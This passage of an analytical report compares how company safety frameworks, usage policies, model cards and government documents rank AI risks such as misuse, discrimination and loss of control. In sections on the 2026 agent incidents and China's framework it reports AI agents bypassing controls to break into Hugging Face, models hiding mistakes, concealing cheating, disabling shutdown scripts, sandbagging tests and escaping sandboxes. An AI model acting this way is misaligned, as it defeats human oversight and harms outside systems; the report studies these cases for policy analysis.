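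Companies mentioned collaboration more than the other groups did, but security and privacy less. Governments mentioned security more, and accountability significantly less than the academic and non-profit group. Misuse is not one of the ten topics, but the closest is security, whose keywords include "cyberattack" and "hacks". The result for companies is therefore consistent with Schiff's result on misuse. Most of the 27 proposals did not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and Zeng and colleagues urged future authors to plan for both.

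According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the leading topics in the study's academic and non-profit group were humanity, privacy and accountability. This gives little support to the idea that academics put fairness first. However, humanity will tend to come up more often than fairness because its keywords, which include "dignity", "freedom" and "education", are more general than those for fairness, which are mostly variants of justice, bias and discrimination.

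Keywords also miss differences in meaning. Zeng and colleagues give the example of "race", which can refer to an arms race between countries or to discrimination against people. "Security" and "control" can also refer to quite different risks.

The groups are too small for firm conclusions. Japan's communications ministry wrote two of the four government documents. Eight organisations wrote the ten industry documents, with two each from Microsoft and IBM. The grouping is also debatable, because it puts the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, with academia and non-profits, and OpenAI, which then called itself a non-profit, with industry. Comparing ten topics across three pairs of groups gives 30 possible tests. At the team's 5% threshold, one or two would probably look significant by chance.

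*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covered a much larger sample of 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages. Governments and companies each produced 24% of them, non-governmental and civil society organisations 17%, other non-profits 16% and academic institutions 12.5%. Team members recorded which principles each document contained and grouped them into 17 categories. One person then reviewed all the coding.

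Each sector's documents mentioned a different principle most often. Transparency appeared in 89.5% of government documents, reliability in 87.5% of company documents and fairness in 88.2% of those from non-governmental and civil society organisations. Each principle was also common across the whole sample, so these rankings are weak evidence of different priorities. Reliability, for example, appeared in 78% of all 200 documents, which works out at about 75% of those that did not come from companies. Companies therefore mentioned reliability only about 12 percentage points more often than other organisations did.

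The category also combines reliability with safety, security and trustworthiness. A company could qualify by promising accurate software or protection from hackers, or by saying that it wanted users to trust its products. The category's high score is therefore not evidence that companies either prioritized or neglected misuse.

Corrêa and colleagues also classified documents by whether they focused on current problems, long-term problems or both. Only three of the 200 documents (1.5%) fell into the long-term category, which covers subjects such as superintelligence and AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones. The team attributes 66% of the category to academic institutions and 33% to non-profits, which appears to mean that academic institutions wrote two of the documents and a non-profit wrote one. Three documents are too few to show that academics gave loss of control more attention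 than other sectors did.

If the other percentages work the same way, companies wrote about 31 of the 93 or so documents that focused only on current problems. That would be about 65% of all company documents, compared with about 41% of documents from other sectors. Companies would have been less likely than other sectors to discuss the subjects in the two remaining categories, which include autonomous weapons, job losses and threats to democracy as well as existential risk. These categories are too broad to show which subjects companies left out.

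### Do the three comparisons agree?

| | Schiff and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (from companies) | 112 (26) | 27 (10) | 200 (48) |
| Measure | Score from 0 to 2 | Keyword frequency | Presence |
| Fairness | Important in all sectors and a relative priority for companies | No sector difference highlighted | Leading principle for non-governmental organisations |
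| Misuse | Companies below non-governmental organisations | Companies lower on security | No separate category |
| Advanced AI | Among the least covered topics | Absent from most documents | Sole focus of three documents |

The studies agree most clearly that advanced AI received little attention. Thilo Hagendorff reached the same conclusion in an earlier review of 21 documents. Corrêa and colleagues report that he also found little discussion of misuse, disinformation or unemployment. This is compatible with the idea that safety researchers stress loss of control, because none of the three comparisons has a separate group for them. But it shows that their concern had not spread far into the principles other organisations published.

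Two of the three studies rank companies below at least one other sector in their emphasis on misuse, and the third can't measure it. The evidence on security is less clear. Companies wrote relatively little about it in Zeng's sample, yet the category that includes security was their most common principle in Corrêa's. These findings are compatible, because most company documents could mention reliability or safety in a sentence while few discuss security at length. Companies mentioned privacy less in Zeng's sample but treated it as one of the leading topics in Schiff's.

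The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the samples overlap. Schiff's team checked its collection against Jobin's. Corrêa's team drew on two existing inventories, including the online platform that Zeng's team had built for its own collection. Eight of the ten industry documents in Zeng's study also appear in Jobin's list, including the principles published by Google, SAP and Sony. A few well-known company statements therefore influenced several of the reviews.

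Another limitation is that almost all of these documents contain few firm commitments. Corrêa and colleagues found that 98% of their sample were guidelines without legal force, and that only 2% offered practical tools for putting principles into effect. The three comparisons therefore can't show which risks an organisation acted on.

### Documents published after 2019

Schiff's documents all date from more than three years before the public release of ChatGPT. Corrêa's collection runs later, but 64.5% of it dates from 2017 to 2019. The results therefore mainly reflect how organisations described AI when they were writing about hiring tools, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers' attention to cyberattacks and weapons grew years later, so the low priority that companies gave misuse before mid-2019 is a poor guide to their current documents.

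Later studies have repeated parts of the comparison. *Evaluation of Document Similarity between Corporate AI Ethics Guideline and UNESCO’s AI* (Suzuki, 2023) collected AI ethics guidelines from 49 technology companies between December 2022 and April 2023. It used a language model to measure how closely each guideline matched ten themes in the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The companies gave less weight than UNESCO to sustainability and local cultures, but largely agreed with it on privacy and data protection.

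Suzuki notes that this overlaps with the earlier findings on sectors. It suggests that companies continued to leave out some societal concerns, but a comparison with one UN document can't show how companies differ from universities or non-profits. The comparison also covers only UNESCO's themes, so it would miss any new company interest in other risks. Suzuki collected the guidelines in 2022 and 2023, but companies may have written some of them years earlier.

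*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also finds that company principles omit environmental sustainability. It reports that they leave out regulation and a future shock to the labour market too, and that few documents from any sector express caution about dangerous capabilities or weapons, or pay attention to future AI systems. Its result on jobs is stronger than that of Schiff and colleagues, who found some company documents that expressed concern about unemployment, though these companies may have seen it as a problem for governments to solve. Both studies still place job losses low among company concerns.

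## Which risks do company documents stress?

The AI ethics principles that companies published before 2020 did not put misuse first, but companies now write several other kinds of document about AI risk. The common claim that companies stress misuse most holds for usage policies, which set rules for users. It holds with qualifications for company safety frameworks, where misuse has the most categories but automated AI research and loss of control also carry serious consequences. It fails for taxonomies by company researchers and for model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, because both give more space to discrimination, unreliable output and other harms that need no malicious user.

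### Company safety frameworks

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), revised that September.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, needs a separate row in the comparison because it fits under neither misuse nor loss of control. Nobody has to intend harm, and the systems may do exactly what their developers want. Anthropic tracks it partly because faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

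| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | One category | One category |
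| Loss of control | One threshold | No tracked category, but some safeguards | An exploratory approach |
| What can delay or restrict a release | Automated research can delay a release under certain conditions; weapons capabilities restrict what users can do | A High or Critical rating, until safeguards are in place | Reaching a critical capability level, until reviewers accept the company's case for safety |
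| No category of their own | Cyberattacks, manipulation, discrimination, job losses | Manipulation, discrimination, job losses | Discrimination, job losses |

Misuse has the most categories in all three frameworks, which supports the common claim. But it leads in Anthropic's only because Anthropic has separate thresholds for existing and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic merged them, misuse, loss of control and automated research would have one threshold each.

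The frameworks also differ in which kinds of misuse they track. OpenAI's has a category for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's has no threshold for them. Cyberattacks were the first risk for which OpenAI gave a model its highest rating.

#### What Anthropic's thresholds trigger

Anthropic's first weapons threshold applies when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second applies when a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon of this kind. In both cases, Anthropic plans to block dangerous requests with filters, exempt only trusted users, and keep testing for ways around these protections.

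Anthropic's threshold for loss of control covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it when it can act independently and deceive well enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety. For this threshold, the company mainly plans to publish reports on what its systems can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

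Automated research is the only threshold tied to a commitment to delay. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and if its own protections fall short of theirs.

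Automated research triggers this commitment, but the argument for safety has to address other dangers too. Anthropic's recommendations call for evidence that neither users nor company insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. This evidence covers both misuse and loss of control, and the framework does not rank one above the other.

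Anthropic's policy once attached a stronger consequence to misuse. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. A weapons capability without adequate protections could have required a pause, whatever competitors were doing. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could let the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. It still says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its commitments don't cover, but the company would decide whether to do so.

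Loss of control became more prominent in the same period. Under the previous version, Anthropic (2026) had to make a case about the dangers of misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) only once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but found it increasingly hard to be sure, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The current framework has a separate threshold for misaligned systems. This threshold probably dates from the February 2026 rewrite, since Anthropic lists no later change that introduced it.

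Anthropic's reporting rules for models it uses only internally also stress loss of control and automated research. Anthropic must cover such a model in a regular risk report if the model poses significantly greater risks of either kind than earlier models did. A greater ability to help with weapons does not trigger this requirement. The difference is reasonable, since outsiders would have to steal an internal model to misuse it, but it shows that a company can put other risks ahead of misuse before a release.

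#### Cyber capabilities in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, its term for automated AI research. OpenAI also studies what it calls Research Categories but doesn't apply the same rules to them. Several of these, such as a model's ability to copy itself or undermine safeguards, concern loss of control.

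The cybersecurity category is hard to assign to misuse alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A test result showing this ability would be evidence both that a criminal could use the model to attack a hospital and that the model could break into a system nobody had told it to attack.

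According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, cybersecurity is the only category in the framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Counting that category purely as misuse therefore understates how much weight OpenAI gives loss of control. The commentary welcomes the revision's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, since the previous version had little more than a sentence on alignment, but judges the proposed safeguards inadequate.

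OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address specific regulatory obligations. The framework sets out risk tiers for four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last two are not tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The same company wrote both documents, so something else must explain the difference, and an obvious candidate is each document's purpose.

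### Changes after the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, had bypassed its internal controls and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, although the people responsible eventually stopped them.

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which added a new type of capability level in some domains, dates from April. Both predate OpenAI's disclosure, so neither can show how companies responded to the incident, and the evidence for that comes from OpenAI.

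On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the document, most of which dated from December 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was building. The company had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and had paused work on it. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest planned training run on hold.

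OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system examines a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computing power required. The company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A company has little reason to use this much extra computing power on a risk it doesn't take seriously, so the monitoring is better evidence of which risks OpenAI stresses than an extra paragraph in a policy would be.

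In September OpenAI added a procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the cases included models that hid mistakes from users or left instructions for future versions of themselves. In another case, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. OpenAI cautioned that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

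The timing suggests that outside pressure also played a part. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and that the company had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and that it would develop criteria for reporting such unauthorised behaviour. The new procedure commits OpenAI to publishing information about loss of control, which is a weaker commitment than a rule that can stop a release.

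By November, OpenAI was describing its safety work largely as controlling its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides this work into three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When it uses models internally, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour. The third stage is external release, and its heading mentions protection against misuse as well as misalignment.

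OpenAI therefore gave more weight to loss of control in its practices and in the documents around its framework. It is less clear whether the framework itself changed in this way, because the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a rewritten version. They do include an article on detecting misalignment and another on a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

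Misuse risk continued to affect how OpenAI released its models. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI limited access to a small group of vetted customers and said it was seeing more attempts to misuse AI. Vetting customers mainly guards against misuse, since even a trustworthy customer cannot guarantee that a model will behave as intended.

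### Usage policies

Usage policies support the common claim because they are written as rules for customers, a format that also turns other subjects into misuse. For example, a usage policy can forbid an employer from using a model to reject applicants from one ethnic group, and a researcher could count that rule under misuse or discrimination. If the model ranks those applicants lower without the employer intending it, the cause lies in the model and its training, and a rule about the customer's conduct will not correct it. A count of topics in usage policies could therefore show considerable attention to discrimination while missing the kind that fairness researchers often study.

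A usage policy can guard against honest mistakes as well as malice. For example, to protect patients, a company can require a doctor to check a model's medical advice. Such a rule still regulates the customer, so a usage policy is a poor place to look for a company's views on loss of control.

The one partial exception is Anthropic's recommendation that developers with very capable models adopt an internal usage policy for their own staff, including the chief executive. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than public products, so an employee could do more damage than a customer. The exception is partial because the policy still concerns misuse, though by a wider range of people.

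### Taxonomies by company researchers

Company researchers who write taxonomies can include harms that no customer intends, and the best-known taxonomies cover such harms at length. The taxonomy of language model risks that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021 has 21 entries in six groups. Four entries (19%) are malicious uses: disinformation, fraud, help with cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance. Another four cover discrimination and toxicity, and four more cover effects on jobs, inequality, creative work and the environment. The other nine cover private or dangerous information, misinformation, and harms from the way people interact with AI systems.

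Misuse is tied as the largest of the six groups, but about four-fifths of the entries concern other risks. In a company safety framework, by contrast, misuse and automated research take up most of the list, and discrimination does not appear.

The 2023 taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, whose first author worked at Google, puts even less emphasis on misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* lists its five categories as harms of representation, allocation, quality of service, relations between people, and social systems. A system that wrongly denies someone a loan causes an allocative harm, while a speech recogniser that works badly for some accents causes a quality-of-service harm. Misuse has no category of its own, although deliberate abuse can fit under relations between people. The scheme classifies harms by who is harmed and what they lose, so the culprit's intentions matter less.

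A 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues on the safety of artificial general intelligence identifies four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise from interactions among many people and systems. It concentrates on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. This partly fits the common claim that company documents stress misuse, but misalignment is a concern usually attributed to safety researchers.

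Weidinger's 2021 paper and Shah's 2025 paper both came from DeepMind but had different purposes. The first is a taxonomy of the risks of language models, and the second sets out a technical research approach to severe harm from much more capable systems. On its own, the first would suggest that DeepMind stresses social harm, and the second that it stresses misuse and loss of control.

### What developers write in model cards

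*The AI Model Risk Catalog* is the largest study of the risks that developers mention in model cards. In July 2024 Pooja Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, where large companies and individual programmers share models.

The team searched the cards for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse, and found them in 64,116 cards (14%). In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the standard template unchanged, and others only referred readers to a different card. After the team removed these, 9,668 cards remained, about 2% of the original collection.

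The team then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract each risk as a short phrase and assign it to one of the AI Risk Repository's seven domains. The model's extractions matched human annotations 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards, and its classifications matched 84% of the time on a sample of 50 risks. After removing repeated text and merging similar phrases, the team had 2,863 distinct risks.

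For the main comparison, however, the team counted all 37,401 mentions, including repeats. It compared them with an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository (967 entries from 43 frameworks) and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI.

Developers concentrated on two domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their mentions, against 27% of recorded incidents. AI system safety, failures and limitations made up 37%, against 24% of incidents. Almost all the mentions in the safety domain concerned models that make errors or work poorly in some conditions. Fewer than 1% concerned AI systems pursuing their own goals. The other five domains received much less attention from developers:

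| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

If developers represented companies and researchers represented universities, the misuse figures would contradict the common claim. Researchers gave misuse about four times as large a share as developers did, while developers put discrimination first. Similarly, Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers of leading models discussed discrimination from the start.

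But the study does not compare companies with universities. Individuals wrote many of the cards, and the researchers' entries include taxonomies from companies such as DeepMind. The results are better evidence about model cards as a type of document than about the institutions behind them. A developer who has just tested a model knows where it fails, but may have little idea who will download it or why. The catalogue includes problems with texts longer than 128 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text) and a bias towards female anime characters, both of which a developer could notice without considering the wider effects of AI.

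Copying also affects the percentages. Each distinct risk was mentioned 13 times on average, perhaps partly because developers who adapt an existing model often keep the original card's text. Counting every mention therefore gives extra weight to developers whose model cards are widely copied. It measures what Hugging Face readers are likely to see, but exaggerates how many developers independently decided that a risk was important.

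Errors by the language model are unlikely to explain the low figure for misuse. When the team tested its method on the AI Risk Repository, the model's labels matched the human coders' labels 83% of the time. When they differed, the model most often chose misuse. If it also overused that label on the model cards, the true figure would be below 4%, although the team reviewed the catalogue by hand and found few errors.

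The share for misuse was about four times as high in developers' 2024 cards as in a smaller collection from 2022, and the share for privacy and security rose about sixfold. Rao and colleagues suggest that models working with images, audio or video contributed to both increases. Misuse was still far less common than discrimination, which had overtaken AI system safety as the most common domain.

Rao and colleagues treat the gap between the 4% of mentions and the 22% of incidents as a blind spot. That conclusion depends on the incident database representing harm fairly. The database draws on news reports, which favour sudden and visible events such as a scam with a fake video. Job losses or a slow rise in inequality rarely produce a single event to report, as the team acknowledges when it defends researchers' attention to social harm. A count of incidents also does not distinguish a small fraud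 from an attack that affects thousands of people. The comparison still shows that developers rarely warn about a type of harm that already occurs.

The recorded misuse also differs from the misuse that companies track in their safety frameworks. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of all incidents, while disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence accounted for 7%. Together these make up nearly all the recorded misuse, and cyberattacks and weapons make up almost none. A company can therefore put misuse first in its safety framework and still leave out the kinds that people most often report. The database covered events only up to January 2025, so it excludes the attacks of 2026.

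### Do other policies cover the harms that safety frameworks omit?

Critics object that company safety frameworks leave out too much. None of the three frameworks lists discrimination, ordinary fraud or job losses among the capabilities it tracks. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version had a category for it, and its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests.

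In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework. OpenAI had explained that the framework was for risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, which persuasion did not, and that it was only one part of the company's wider safety work. Mowshowitz accepted that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He noted that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category, which would have let it continue studying the risk without setting a threshold, and that other companies' frameworks also left persuasion out. Google DeepMind later added a category for harmful manipulation.

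On everyday harms, Anthropic similarly says that its framework concerns only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems, and that its usage policy and its research on AI's social effects deal with other concerns. Companies publish material on these subjects elsewhere. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers and published an article on disrupting deceptive operations that used AI.

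This is a good reply to the charge that companies ignore everyday harms. A list of biological, cyber and research capabilities was never meant to include every risk, and a framework that covered them all might give too little attention to the worst. The reply is weaker against the charge that companies treat everyday harms as less important. The safety frameworks contain thresholds that can hold back or restrict a model, whereas a usage policy restricts customers. A company could follow both documents and still release a model that discriminates, unless another rule prevented it.

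OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also weakens the argument that manipulation does not belong in a framework for severe risks, because it includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside those for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI may have written the manipulation tiers only because regulators expected them, but they show that the company could treat manipulation the same way as other severe risks.

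## Which risks do government documents stress?

Governments rank AI risks differently. US federal documents on AI mention misuse more often than discrimination, and rarely mention loss of control. The European Union (EU) treats misuse and loss of control as the main dangers of the most capable models, but its AI Act covers many more kinds of system and has detailed rules meant to prevent discrimination. China's latest framework emphasizes loss of control more than discrimination, and counts foreign export controls on chips as a safety risk.

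### Company policies and government rules in AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the most direct comparison of company and government documents. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues read 16 policies from nine AI developers and eight government policies from the EU, the United States and mainland China. They went through every line without using language models and recorded each risk that a policy named. They grouped the 314 risks into 45 categories, 16 broader groups and four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

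The team grouped the company documents, all of them usage policies, terms of service or licences, into 13 sets. It left out company safety frameworks because it wanted rules that legally prohibit something. The government documents are the EU's data protection law and AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The study compares rules for customers with rules that mostly bind companies and public agencies, so some of the differences come from document type.

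| Risk category | Company policy sets (of 13) | Jurisdictions (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 13 | 3 |
| Other unlawful activities | 13 | 3 |
| Harassment | 13 | Fewer than 3 |
| Celebrating suffering | 12 | Fewer than 3 |
| Child sexual abuse content | 12 | Fewer than 3 |
| Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property | 7 | 3 |
| Unsafe autonomous operation of systems | 6 | 3 |
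| Unfair market practices | 2 | 3 |
| Disrupting social order | 2 | 1 (China) |
| Disempowering workers | 0 | 1 (United States) |

Companies agreed most on privacy, crime and offensive content that a user might ask a model to produce. The three jurisdictions also agreed on privacy and crime, as well as on automated decisions, discrimination and unfair competition. The study reports seven categories common to all three jurisdictions but lists ten.

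Companies also named more risk categories overall. The policies of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 categories. The EU and China each covered 23 (51%), while the US figure is 20 in one part of the study and 16 in another. The EU's 23 include risks that appear only in the non-binding introductions to the two laws, and the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven categories.

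Each jurisdiction had concerns of its own. Only the EU named systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. The US executive order warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights or worsen their jobs. Only China named threats to social order, and only its generative AI rules named damage to a person's dignity, honour and reputation. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies in the study, covered more than 90% of the risks in those rules.

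Counting entries in the list of 314 specific risks is a poor way to rank risks, because Zeng, Klyman and colleagues divided some more finely than others. They created 60 entries by pairing every kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, so discrimination makes up 19% of the specific risks but only two of the 45 categories (4%). They split privacy in a similar way, into 72 entries.

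The study also provides little information about loss of control. Its closest category, unsafe autonomous operation, covers AI that runs other systems without human supervision. This can happen because a person decided to remove the supervisor, without the AI acting against anyone's intentions.

The results describe policies as they stood in mid-2024, and several have since changed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the only government document in the study that named the disempowerment of workers no longer applies. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU has since amended it. In 2025, China turned one of the five Chinese documents, its basic security requirements for generative AI, into a national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have also revised their usage policies.

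### Four official documents on the same three risks

Government documents differ from one another as much as company documents do. The table compares four government documents on discrimination, misuse and loss of control.

| | Discrimination | Misuse | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile (US, 2024) | Own category | Several categories, including weapons information | No category | Voluntary |
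| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (EU, 2025) | Not one of the four specified risks | Three of the four specified risks | One of the four specified risks | Voluntary to sign, then a commitment |
| *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (UK, 2023) | An example of poor performance | Own entry | Own entry | None |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (China, 2026) | Own entry | Own section on cyberattacks, among other entries | A guiding principle and several entries | Guidance |

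NIST's profile lists 12 risks in alphabetical order, so the order does not indicate priority. Harmful bias is one of them. Misuse falls under several, because NIST grouped risks by subject, such as information security or abusive content, rather than by whether someone intends harm. NIST included only risks for which evidence already existed and excluded speculative risks from more advanced systems. It therefore left out loss of control, which GovAI had asked it to add. This does not mean that NIST judged the risk to be minor, and the agent incidents of 2026 might well meet its requirement for evidence now.

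The safety and security chapter of the EU's code applies only to the most capable models. It specifies the same four risks as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that sign the code agree to assess each risk and to proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The first draft, from November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version does not specify it. Signatories must still consider other risks to fundamental rights, though they have more freedom to decide which ones matter.

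The UK Government Office for Science's paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit lists, among other risks, new capabilities for malicious users, poor performance that leads to biased decisions, and loss of human control over an autonomous model. It also describes five possible situations in 2030, one of which centres on disruption to jobs. The paper was meant to help officials think about an uncertain future and sets no requirements, so all three risks score zero for consequence.

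#### China's framework

China's framework is the newest of the four. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 14 September 2026. China's internet regulator guided the work, and state research bodies, universities and companies helped draft it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three groups: those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. The inherent group has 17 entries. One covers biased or discriminatory algorithms, and two others mention biased training data. Another covers models that break rules to complete a task, deceive the people testing them or refuse instructions. Discrimination and loss of control therefore make up about equal shares of the entries in this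 group.

Loss of control is much more prominent in the rest of the text. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent it and keep AI under human control. TC260 also says that AI systems could improve themselves faster than people can foresee or manage. A separate box describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. Another appendix is entirely about managing the risks of AI agents.

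The framework's section on cybersecurity covers both misuse and loss of control. One entry concerns attackers who use a model, instructed in ordinary language, to carry out attacks that once required expertise. Another concerns agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. A researcher who coded the whole section as misuse would miss the loss-of-control risk, as with OpenAI's cybersecurity category.

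TC260's framework has shown more concern about loss of control with each version. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2024 version said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and the principle on preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in that version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The 2026 version refers to reported events as well as possible ones.

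Other entries reflect interests particular to the Chinese state. TC260 treats export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent safety risk of AI. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, notes that the framework also covers threats to China's ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It argues that the United States sees AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society.

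That contrast is too simple. Human control is one of the framework's central themes, and US federal documents rarely discuss AI systems with goals of their own, as the next set of counts shows. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks. He attributed the difference to "how risks are framed and prioritised", according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

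China has also started to impose duties related to loss of control. Outlook India reports that three Chinese government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and officials have begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents.

#### Differences within one government

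A single government can also stress different risks in different documents. The EU's code does not specify discrimination as a risk, but the AI Act sets rules for systems used in hiring, lending and education partly because they can discriminate. The EU put most of its rules on fairness outside the code, so the code read alone could wrongly suggest that the EU had lost interest in fairness.

The 2023 US executive order required NIST to write the generative AI profile. The order discussed harm to workers at length, but the profile has no category for it, even though the same administration issued both documents within nine months. The order instructed the whole federal government, while the profile gives technical advice to organisations that develop or use generative AI. Those organisations have little control over the labour market.

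### What US federal documents cover

Four documents are too few to show what governments usually write about. The largest set of counts comes from an MIT-led project that sorts laws and policies from AGORA into the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. AGORA is an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

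CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents. The total had passed 1,000 by April 2026, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used these classifications in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* to study 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Each document was scored for each risk as having no coverage, minimal coverage (no more than a few sentences and no specific measures) or good coverage (clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph). The last column below shows how many of the documents that mentioned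 a risk gave it good coverage.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Good coverage, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
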